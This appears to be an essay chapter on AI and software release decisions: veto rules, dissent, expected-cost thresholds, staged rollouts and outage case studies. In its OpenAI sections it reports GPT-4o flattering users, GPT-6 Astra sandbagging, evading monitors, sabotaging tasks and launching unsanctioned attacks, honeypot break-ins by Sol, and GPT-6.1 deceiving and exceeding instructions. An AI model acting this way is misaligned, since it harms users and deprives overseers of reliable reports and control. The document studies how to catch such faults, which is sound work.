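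In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

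OpenAI's principles for assessors give the company time to fix a problem before assessors publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use. For other faults, it may mean that the public learns of a problem only after the company has decided what to do about it. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although use by the company's own staff is already a release.

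The terms these assessors describe do not give any of them a vote on a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. The most promising answer is a less noticed part of Transluce's agreement, under which the board's safety committee receives Transluce's full, unredacted findings and Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee can delay a release but depends heavily on executives for information, so an independent report gives it the information it most lacks. But the report has to arrive before the decision, which a six-week pilot does not guarantee.

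### One person or a committee

Committees have an obvious advantage, because several people notice more than one. Suppose each member of a committee of three recognises 70% of bad releases and wrongly objects to 10% of good ones, and their judgements are independent. The result depends on the voting rule:

| Rule | Bad releases stopped | Good releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 70% | 10% |
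| Majority of three | 78% | 3% |
| Any one of three can block | 97% | 27% |

A majority vote does better than one person on both counts, but members who all read the same briefing are not independent. If the briefing omits the decisive fact for one in five bad releases, and nobody objects without it, the majority stops only 0.8 × 78% ≈ 63% of bad releases, fewer than one person who reads the underlying reports would stop.

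A committee also recreates the problem of many hands on a small scale. Each member can assume that another has checked the difficult part, and afterwards each can say that the committee decided. But a committee is harder to pressure than one executive, and it keeps working when someone is ill or leaves.

In a reasonable arrangement, a committee with varied expertise advises, one person decides and signs, and a separate body can stop the release. OpenAI's structure resembles this, although it assigns the decision to "leadership" rather than to a named person. Waymo has a board decide, which suits a choice that depends on twelve kinds of evidence, provided that the board records each member's vote. For a small team, a second person with the right to block a release may be enough.

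### A veto or only advice

People disagree about whether safety staff should be able to stop a release or only advise against it. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and a safety officer objects to 70% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. With a veto, the officer stops 28 faulty changes and delays 96 sound ones. If the officer can only advise, and a manager follows a random half of the objections, the manager stops 14 faulty changes and delays 48 sound ones. The veto stops 14 more faulty changes but causes 48 more needless delays, so it is worthwhile if a faulty release does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a needless delay.

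That comparison is unfair to a good manager, who would follow correct objections more often than false alarms. If the manager follows 80% of correct objections and 30% of false alarms, advice alone stops about 22 faulty changes and delays about 29 sound ones. The veto then stops only 5.6 more faulty changes and delays 67 more sound ones, so it is justified only if a faulty change does at least 12 times as much harm as a delay. A fault that could kill someone easily meets that condition, but a misplaced button does not.

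Whether a safety officer should be able to veto a release or only advise on it depends largely on how well managers tell good objections from bad ones. Those who favour a veto doubt that managers do this well close to a launch, when the most serious objections are also the most expensive to accept. Those who prefer advice reply that an officer with a veto gets blamed for delays and gets no credit for useful products, and so will object too often. Developers may also stop looking for faults if they think safety is someone else's job. A company can also quietly weaken a veto by appointing someone who never uses it.

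The temporary hold suggested earlier for reviewers avoids some of these problems. A reviewer cannot block a release indefinitely, because a named senior person can let it go ahead, but only after answering the objection in writing. OpenAI's board committee has a stronger version of this power, because it can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. A full veto is easier to defend when the possible harm is irreversible, because a needless delay does far less harm than a mistake.

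### Recorded dissent

Objections tend to get lost as they move up through management. If an objection has to go through three levels and each passes it on 70% of the time, it reaches the top in only 0.7³ ≈ 34% of cases. This can happen simply because managers at each level shorten the report they received, without anyone hiding anything.

The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed seven astronauts. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in cold weather, but their managers overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that the engineers had advised against it and still opposed it.

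Each objection should go into the approval file in the objector's own words. Managers can add a reply, but they cannot edit or summarise the original. A short form is enough if it covers what the person thinks could go wrong, what evidence they have, and what would change their mind. The last item lets the decision-maker order a further test when they might otherwise have to choose between two opinions.

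People will not write such notes if they expect to be punished for them. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to people inside the company who can act on it. The law less clearly protects conversations with outside evaluators.

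Conversations with outside organisations became a subject of dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had dealt with outside organisations within the norms of the time. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the letter, internal policies on outside contacts "were being developed in real time" during that investigation. The letter gives only the researchers' side and does not settle whether the dismissals were justified.

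Either way, Korbak and colleagues were right to warn in their letter that if conduct that was normal one month becomes grounds for dismissal the next, everyone who remains has to guess what is allowed. Cautious employees will then say less than the rules allow, and the safety committee will hear less from the people who know most. A company can protect its confidential information without causing this if it writes down in advance whom staff may talk to, what they may share and who can approve an exception.

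An organisation can check whether it protects people who object to a release by counting their written objections. If a hundred releases produce none, it is more likely that people have learned not to object than that the releases were all excellent. The organisation can also track what happens to objectors over the next two years, including their pay, promotions and assignments, because retaliation is seldom an immediate dismissal.

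## Deciding when the evidence conflicts

Even well-informed decision-makers often have to act on conflicting results. OpenAI faced three such decisions between April 2025 and September 2026. It released a GPT-4o update that scored well but made some testers uneasy, then withdrew it within days. It delayed GPT-6 Astra, then released it with restrictions. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessor but less honest about its actions and less careful to stay within its assigned task.

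### GPT-4o, April 2025

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including ones meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. One added a *reward signal* (a score that training pushes a model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

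Offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

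The company therefore had to decide whether to withhold an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

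ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported, including one that praised a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. These are individual reports, so they give little idea of how many people the update harmed.

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up ratings among their measures, and OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn those ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do at least as well in such a test as one that had not.

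### How much a doubt should count

Suppose that delaying a good change costs *D*, releasing a bad one costs *H*, and the chance that this change is bad is *p*. Releasing it has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. If a delay always reveals a bad change, waiting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*, because waiting loses something only when the change is good. Releasing is the better choice when *p* × *H* is less than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which gives a simple rule:

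release only if *p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If *H* is 50 times *D*, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. At *p* = 1%, the average loss is 0.5*D* from releasing and 0.99*D* from waiting, so the approver should release. At *p* = 5%, the average loss is 2.5*D* from releasing and 0.95*D* from waiting, so the approver should wait.

A vague doubt can easily raise the estimate that far. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about half of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones. They will feel uneasy about 5 bad updates and 99 good ones, so an update that makes them uneasy has a 5/104 ≈ 4.8% chance of being bad, up from 1%. The approver should therefore listen to the testers' unease, even though it is a false alarm about 95% of the time.

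The same calculation applies to the A/B result. If 90% of flattering updates and 90% of sound ones would please the users in the test, a good result leaves the estimate at 4.8%. Neither favourable result for GPT-4o should have reassured anyone about flattery, because the offline tests did not measure it and the A/B test may have rewarded it. An approver who merely counted the results, two in favour and one against, would have missed this.

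The testers may look better in hindsight than they were. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account does not report how often testers had doubts about the others. If they felt uneasy about 30% of good updates, their unease would raise the estimate only from 1% to 1.7%, and launching would have been reasonable at the costs assumed above. A company can learn its testers' false-alarm rate by recording their doubts before each launch and later checking which were justified.

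Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to look for the fault. If a delay reveals a bad change with probability *q*, and the company releases the change otherwise, the threshold becomes *D* / (*D* + *qH*). With *q* at 10% and *H* still 50 times *D*, the threshold rises to about 17%, so a 5% chance of a fault would no longer justify the delay. A short delay with a good test is much easier to justify. If a two-day test for flattery costs a tenth as much as the full delay and catches 80% of flattering models, the threshold is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8 × 50) ≈ 0.25%, so the test would be worth running even if no tester had complained. Researchers had already published sets of questions that test for flattery.

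OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is indirect or qualitative and A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early trial for volunteers before some launches, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification. It was also still unclear who had authorised the update.

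### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Further tests convinced OpenAI that Astra had reached the critical level. One test used only vulnerabilities disclosed in the previous three months, which were unlikely to be in the model's training data. Astra scored 39%, compared with 5.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

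OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had also paused some training for two weeks after other models attacked Hugging Face. By September 1, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also ran "honeypot" tests, which gave a model a very hard task and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. Sol took that chance about half the time (OpenAI reported 56% on September 1 and 48% at the launch two days later), and Astra never did.

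OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported less encouraging results. Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while sabotaging a task. OpenAI said that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that overall Astra respected restrictions better than Sol.

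The bad monitoring result weakens all the clean records as evidence, because a model that can hide misbehaviour is more likely to have a clean record even when it is misbehaving. An approver therefore cannot simply weigh the good results against the bad one. OpenAI conceded part of this point six days after the launch, when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

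OpenAI released Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying subscribers over the following days. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists further restrictions. Companies with enterprise accounts had to switch the model on themselves, and it refused advanced security tasks such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw exists. Automatic monitors could also pause or stop a task that looked unauthorised. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long jobs unrelated to security.

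Later evidence suggests that the launch tests made Astra look better behaved than it was. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

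Around the launch, the newsletter Transformer also quoted an OpenAI monitoring researcher who was "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety work it disliked. OpenAI had more reason for doubt than the perfect honeypot score implied, though none of this proves that it should have held Astra back.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On September 28, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model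 After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The model's improvement made its faults more serious. The model had become more persistent, and Jain said that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, as reported in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). A persistent model that meets an obstacle is more likely to find a way around it, whether or not it has permission. People who hand over a whole task rely largely on the model's own report of what it did, so deception does most damage in the kind of work GPT-6.1 was better at. In terms of the rule, the poor test results raised *p* and the extra capability raised *H*.

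Waiting did real but limited harm. Jackson points out that OpenAI had to scrap the model the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so they only went without the improvement for a while. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The decision also fits the promise OpenAI made after GPT-4o, since deception was on its list of reasons to block a launch. The company's public explanation contained no test scores, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same tests.

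### Where the rule is weak

Nobody can calculate *H*, the harm a bad release would do, to within a factor of two for a flattering chatbot, or probably even a factor of ten. An approver can partly get around this by working backwards from *p*, the probability that the release is bad. If *p* is 5%, waiting is right if a bad release would do more than 19 times as much harm as a needless delay. If *p* is 1%, it would have to do more than 99 times as much. People who disagree widely about the exact harms may still agree that the ratio is above 19, and if they don't, they at least know that this is the point they disagree on.

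The estimate of *p* is easier to skew, because someone who wants to launch can say 1% instead of 5%. It helps if each reviewer writes down an estimate before hearing anyone else's, and if the company later compares those estimates with the share of releases that went wrong.

The rule also leaves out the option of a limited release. Suppose a share *s* of users gets the new version and the rest wait. The expected cost is

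*p* × *s* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*) × *D*

which always lies between the cost of a full delay and the cost of a full release. Giving a change to a random 1% of users is therefore no better than the better of those two choices, unless the company learns something from it. The GPT-4o A/B test was a limited release of this kind. It taught OpenAI nothing useful about flattery, because the company wasn't measuring flattery.

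Restricting what a system may do can work much better than a full delay or an unrestricted release, because some uses account for most of the danger and little of the benefit. Suppose that blocking advanced security tasks removes 90% of *H* and gives up only 10% of the benefit of an immediate release. If *p* is 5% and *H* is 50*D*, the expected loss is 0.05 × 5*D* + 0.95 × 0.1*D* ≈ 0.35*D*, compared with 0.95*D* for the delay and 2.5*D* for the unrestricted release. This is the best argument for how OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability, although the restrictions did much less to address the risk that the model might quietly do poor work. The same reasoning helps explain why the company shelved GPT-6.1. Deception and overreach can appear in any long task, so OpenAI could not have blocked the risky uses without losing most of the useful ones.

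A more serious problem is that the company making the decision bears much of *D*, while others bear much of *H*. Suppose a bad release does harm totalling 50*D*, of which the company bears only a tenth. The company's own threshold is then 1/(1 + 5) ≈ 17% instead of 2%. If the chance of a fault lies between those two figures, a release benefits the company on average but does more harm than good overall, even if the company's estimates are honest.

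Jackson concludes that governments should assess models and decide whether companies may release them. In Jackson's view, OpenAI seems to have been right to shelve GPT-6.1, but it would be foolish to rely on the company and its competitors to keep making such decisions. Some people suspected that OpenAI had scrapped the model for publicity. Jackson doubts this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. If Jackson is right, OpenAI acted against its short-term interest, which is to its credit, but a rival that is further behind has more to gain from a risky launch.

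Moving the decision to a regulator might reverse the distortion but would not remove it. Officials tend to get blamed for harm from something they approved, but hardly at all for benefits that arrived late. A regulator who counted only a tenth of *D* would demand a *p* below 0.2%, ten times stricter than the rule requires. Such caution is easier to defend for the most dangerous models than for ordinary updates, because catastrophic harm is much harder to repair than a late product.

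### Who has to prove what

In practice, people usually argue about whether the team has to show that a change is safe or its critics have to show that it is dangerous, and rarely about thresholds. The rule suggests that the burden of proof should depend on the stakes.

About 4% of the major changes in the FCA's records caused incidents, so 4% is the starting estimate for a change when nothing else is known about it. If *H* is 50 times *D*, the threshold is 2%. The starting estimate is above that, so the people who want to release the change need favourable evidence, such as a test result at least twice as likely from a sound change as from a bad one. If *H* is only 5 times *D*, the threshold rises to about 17%, and critics who want to stop the release need evidence about five times as likely from a bad change as from a sound one.

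OpenAI slowed Astra before it had shown that the model was dangerous, which put the burden on OpenAI to show that it was safe. That same month, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because Anthropic also accepted that somebody had to demonstrate safety but believed that its safeguards did so. Anthropic needs evidence for that belief, just as it would for any claim about a model.

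The Challenger launch is an example of the burden of proof shifting under pressure. The night before, Morton Thiokol's engineers recommended a minimum launch temperature of 53°F (12°C), the lowest at which the shuttle's booster seals had flown. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, told the presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, that Thiokol normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that night it had to prove it was not. The engineers could not prove that with the data they had.

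The engineers' case for delaying the launch was stronger than it seemed. The commission later compared all the earlier launches and found heat damage to the seals in only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but in every launch below that temperature. With seven people on board, this was far more than enough to justify waiting for a warmer day, even though it would not have proved that the shuttle would be lost.

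### The cost of waiting

Someone can object to almost any change, so a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little, and the delays would harm people too. Suppose the medical chatbot from the earlier examples gives 100 harmful answers an hour, and an update would halve that number. Each day of delay then leads to 1,200 preventable harmful answers. Delaying a security patch similarly leaves customers open to attack. Even Astra's dangerous abilities can be used for protection, since the version that OpenAI launched could review code for flaws and help repair them.

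Needless delays are also harder to notice than bad releases. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within three days, but when a company shelves a harmless model, nobody finds out that it would have been harmless. A company can partly correct for this by continuing to test some of the versions it holds back. If later tests clear most of them, its threshold is probably too strict, or its testers raise too many false alarms.

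A weak hunch usually justifies a short delay but not a long one. The person who raises it should try to say what they would expect to find if they were right, so the company can test for that and agree on a date to decide. Testers who can't name the problem, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o, can still compare the old and new versions side by side and collect the answers that bother them. After a day or two, either the examples will have something in common or the doubt will look much weaker.

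If a release could cause severe and irreversible harm, it is safer to delay it until a specified result is achieved than until a set date. On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra only after it had put new safety and security requirements in place. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said such pauses are meant to give laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length. But Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long a company waits will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. If nobody can say what result would end the delay, the company will probably end it when a competitor releases something better.

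## Releasing in stages and taking a change back

Reviewers approve a change based on a prediction of how it will behave, and some predictions will be wrong. A company can limit the damage by releasing the new version to people gradually, deciding beforehand what would make it halt the release, and keeping the ability to restore the old version. The new version may still have faults, but they will affect fewer people before someone notices them, and the harm will end sooner.

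The benefit of releasing in stages is hard to measure. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze expects canary releases to prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users. This is Waze's own estimate, and even if it is right, the other three quarters of incidents need some other defence.

### Running the new version unseen

The safest way to begin is to test the new version without showing users its answers. The operator copies real requests to the new version while the old version answers the users, then compares the two sets of answers and discards the new ones. Google calls this *traffic teeing*. A chatbot that receives 1,000,000 questions an hour would produce 30,000 comparisons in under two minutes. The operator pays for twice the computing, though, and grading the answers takes much longer than collecting them.

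If the two versions share a cache (a store of recent results), the results of the copied requests are often already there, and the new version looks faster than it is. Systems that act on the world are harder to run this way. Google warns that artificial traffic on a billing system could lead to real charges on customers' cards. Similarly, an unseen copy of an AI agent could send every email a second time. If the operator blocks the copy from sending email, it gets no replies, and the operator can't learn how it would have handled them. Even with a chatbot, users see and respond to only the old version's answers, so the company has to give people the new version to learn how they respond to it.

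### The first 1%

Google might install new server software on a few machines in one data centre, then on all the machines there, then worldwide, observing it for a period after each step. When Google can switch on a feature separately, it usually tries the feature on 1% to 10% of users before extending it to more.

The length of each period depends on how rare a fault the company wants to see. If 1% of the chatbot's users have the new version, they ask 10,000 questions an hour, so a fault in one answer in 10,000 appears about once an hour. By the rule of three, the company needs 30,000 answers, or three hours, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The same rule gives the wait for other faults:

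| How often the fault occurs | Wait with 1% of users | Wait with 10% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 answer in 1,000 | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 hours | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.5 days | 30 hours |

A harmful answer serves as a warning only if someone recognises it. If users and monitors together recognise one in ten such answers, the chance of a warning within three hours is only 26%, and every wait in the table becomes ten times as long.

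The old version often has the same fault at a lower rate, in which case you can't tell from a single bad answer that the new version is worse. Suppose the old version gives one harmful answer in 10,000 and the new one gives two. At 10,000 answers an hour, the new version will give about six harmful answers in three hours, compared with three from the old one. A rule that stops the release at seven harmful answers would wrongly stop a version as good as the old one 3% of the time, but would catch the worse version only 39% of the time. With a limit of 19 over 12 hours, the rule would catch the worse version 87% of the time and wrongly stop an equally good one about 4% of the time.

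The operator has to count each version's errors separately. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the service's overall error rate rises by one percentage point, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. The two versions also have to run at the same time, because a team that releases on Monday and compares the results with the day before is comparing a working day with a weekend.

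However long the first stage lasts, it won't reveal a fault that affects only people outside it. If a fault affects the records of only one hospital in 500, a trial at five randomly chosen hospitals has a 99% chance of missing it. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends running different stages in different parts of the world, partly because the mix of traffic varies. The time of day also matters, because faults that depend on load typically appear only when a service is busy. Three quiet hours at night might give the chatbot's operator enough answers without revealing any of those faults.

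AI makes it harder to wait this long. Google's engineers strongly advise running only one canary at a time, because overlapping releases can contaminate each other's results. A team that releases 20 changes a day can then give each one 72 minutes, which at 1% of the chatbot's traffic is enough to find a fault that affects one use in 4,000. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write in *AI in SRE* that some organisations aim to increase productivity up to fourfold with AI coding assistants. If that meant 80 changes a day, each would get 18 minutes, which is only enough to find a fault that affects one use in 1,000. The team could widen the first stage to 4% of users, but a bad version would then harm people four times as fast.

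### Deciding what stops the release

The team should write its stop conditions before anyone receives the new version, for the same reason that it sets pass marks before a test. For the medical chatbot, the conditions might be one confirmed answer that could have killed someone, 19 harmful answers within 12 hours, or ten minutes without monitoring data. Missing data is included because a version that crashes may also stop reporting its errors. Software can apply the numerical limits without waiting for a person. Google's installation tools typically monitor new software for a while and automatically roll it back if they detect a problem.

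Like extra blocking criteria, extra stop conditions raise the chance of halting a sound release. Google suggests comparing perhaps a dozen measures at most, and warns that operators may ignore or disable a check that gives noisy results. Each measure must also cover the right period, because an hourly error count read half an hour into a release includes errors from before the release began.

### Switches and rollback

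When a release meets a stop condition, the operator should usually restore the old version before looking for the cause. Google tells its engineers to "roll back first and diagnose afterward". Google Cloud explains that people who write a fix while users are seeing errors tend to make mistakes, and that these hurried fixes have sometimes failed or made things worse.

Unlike a rollback, an off switch disables one feature while the rest of the new version keeps running, so a team that has released ten changes together can withdraw one of them. Switches are especially useful on phones, where a company can't replace an app as quickly as a web page. Developers can include a new feature in the app but leave it off until the app receives a configuration file that turns it on. If the feature causes trouble, they can turn it off the same way.

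Teams need to rehearse both methods. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a 2016 YouTube outage that came after engineers changed a caching setting. They were fairly sure the change was harmless and released it everywhere at once. A risky attempt to reduce the load then caused a chain of further failures. On another occasion, an engineer prevented a major outage only by unplugging the desktop computer that was sending out a change. Even a successful rollback can be slow. OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o took about a day.

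A rollback can also fail because the old version no longer works with the data and systems around it. The new version may have saved records in a format that the old one can't read, and at Knight Capital the old code was itself dangerous. Gradual release makes this problem worse because old and new parts run side by side for longer. In March 2022, according to Walcer and colleagues, Google's engineers removed a database field after deleting the code that used it. One part of the system received updates slowly and was still running that code, so customers could not complete their payments.

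### Google Cloud, June 2025

The new policy checks in the Google quota service that crashed in June 2025 came with a "red-button" to disable them, according to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). But the checks had no feature flag to turn them on gradually, starting with internal projects, and they did not properly handle errors such as the one that the blank fields caused.

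The switch worked fairly well. Engineers began investigating within two minutes and identified the cause within ten. The switch was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40. But one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read. Google had not programmed them to wait for random, increasing intervals between attempts. The outage also disabled Google's system for informing customers, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

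Google promised to roll out policy data in stages, as it already did with code, even where the business wants every region to have the same data almost at once. It also promised to make the service *fail open*, so that requests go through if a check breaks. This is sensible for quotas, since the worst result is that some customers use more than their share. But the same system also handles authorisation, where failing open would be a bad choice because it could let someone read a confidential file without permission.

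### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare was releasing its database change gradually on November 18, 2025, which made the fault harder to understand. Every five minutes, a query rebuilt the bot detector's file, which Cloudflare's systems then sent to the whole network. The file was bad if the query ran on a part of the database that already had the change, and good otherwise. The network therefore repeatedly failed and recovered until every part of the database had the change. Program errors rarely behave this way, which is partly why Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack. The company's status page, which another provider hosts, also went down by coincidence.

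The bot detector normally used about 60 traits of a request and had a limit of 200. When the file listing the traits passed that limit, the newer version of the traffic software returned error pages. The older version, which some customers still used, kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who had set it to block bots would have turned away many real people. Letting requests through when the detector failed would have been better here, though a customer under attack might prefer to block them.

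Cloudflare plans to check the files it generates as strictly as it checks input from users, and to add more switches that disable a feature everywhere. Releasing the files in stages would probably have helped more. If each new file had gone to 1% of the servers for a minute, those servers would have failed and the rest could have kept the previous file. Cloudflare sends these files out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and CrowdStrike skipped stages for the same reason. But a one-minute delay is a small drawback for a file that changes every five minutes.

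### Microsoft, November 2026

A fault can also go undetected through every stage and appear months later. On November 12, 2026, many Microsoft 365 customers lost access to email and other services. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) dates the outage from 16:20 UTC to 16:10 the next day. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July, in an update to the gateway servers that carry traffic to its email system. It released the update in stages over several weeks, then ran it worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to the preliminary report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

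The defect caused *lock contention*, in which many processes compete for the same resource and hold each other up. The problem is worse on machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). The tests therefore ran mostly on the machines least likely to fail, although a weak machine seems like the natural worst case for a load test.

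Microsoft's final report (2026) lists three conditions that together set off the defect: some gateway capacity was out of service, traffic from the chat program Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The preliminary report had put the missing capacity at nearly 14%, so even without the Teams traffic, the remaining servers each carried 1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16 times their usual load. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to others, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, so each one still working would have received at least five times its usual share of the traffic.

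The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. This matters because a company can choose when to do maintenance. Microsoft also states that the three conditions together were within normal operating limits, so it could have tested for them.

Waiting for all three conditions to coincide naturally would have taken too long. If peak traffic lasts for a quarter of all hours, and each of the other two conditions holds for 2% of them, all three coincide in about one hour in 10,000, or once every 14 months. (These frequencies are invented, and the calculation treats the conditions as independent.) A three-week staged release would have at most a 5% chance of including such an hour. It is better to create the conditions deliberately by gradually increasing the traffic to a few of the newest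 servers, with engineers ready to intervene.

The long delay also made the change hard to take back. Constantin quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, as saying that the company's normal rollback and feature flags could not quickly undo a defect several months old. Engineers restarted servers, but they failed again when traffic returned. The engineers then wrote a new update that restored the earlier behaviour of the Windows code. Google tries to avoid this sort of repair under pressure.

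Keeping an off switch for every change would make it easier to undo a change when a fault appears late, but old switches are dangerous, as Knight Capital found when it reused one. Each switch needs an owner and a removal date, and the team has to review its removal like any other change.

Running two different systems offers some protection against hidden faults. In March 2020, a shift in traffic triggered an unknown bug in a network device that Google used throughout one network, but a separate network carried the high-priority traffic. Microsoft had two different gateway systems, but moving Teams from one to the other added the load that exposed the defect.

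### Harms that develop slowly

All of these faults eventually produced errors that a computer could count, but some harms from chatbots develop over months without producing any. Imagine a new version so agreeable that 2% of its users become dependent on it within three months and start to neglect their friends. With 100,000 people in the first stage, 2,000 would eventually be affected, but almost no sign of this would be visible after three days. No single conversation would look wrong. The usual measures might even improve, because these people would use the chatbot more.

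One remedy is to keep a random group on the old version for several months after everyone else has moved, and to ask both groups the same questions about their lives. If 3% of people with the old version and 5% of those with the new one report signs of dependence, a survey of 5,000 people in each group would show the difference clearly, with a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points. But by then most users would have had the new version for months. The company would also have released other changes, so it might not know which change caused the difference. For changes to a chatbot's personality or memory, a first stage that lasts months is safer, though few companies will want to wait that long.

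A rollback may not repair this kind of harm and could add to it. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company may be distressed when its manner changes overnight.

### What nobody can take back

Google's estimate of the damage a canary can do covers only a service's availability, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks. If a new version shows someone else's private record in one use in 100, three hours at 1% of the chatbot's traffic would expose 300 records. A full release would expose 30,000 in the same time. The small stage limits the number of leaks but can't undo the 300 that have already happened. For faults like this, it makes sense to spend most of the time on the unseen run, using invented records instead of real ones where possible.

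Actions by AI agents vary more in how easily they can be undone. An agent's mistaken edit to a document is easy to undo if an earlier copy exists, but a payment or a deleted file may be impossible to recover. The operator can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If an agent's payments are held for 24 hours, someone can cancel them during that time. Where delay is impractical, a cap limits the loss, much as Waymo limits the mileage of a new version. For example, the operator could limit an agent's spending to £1,000 a day during its first stage.

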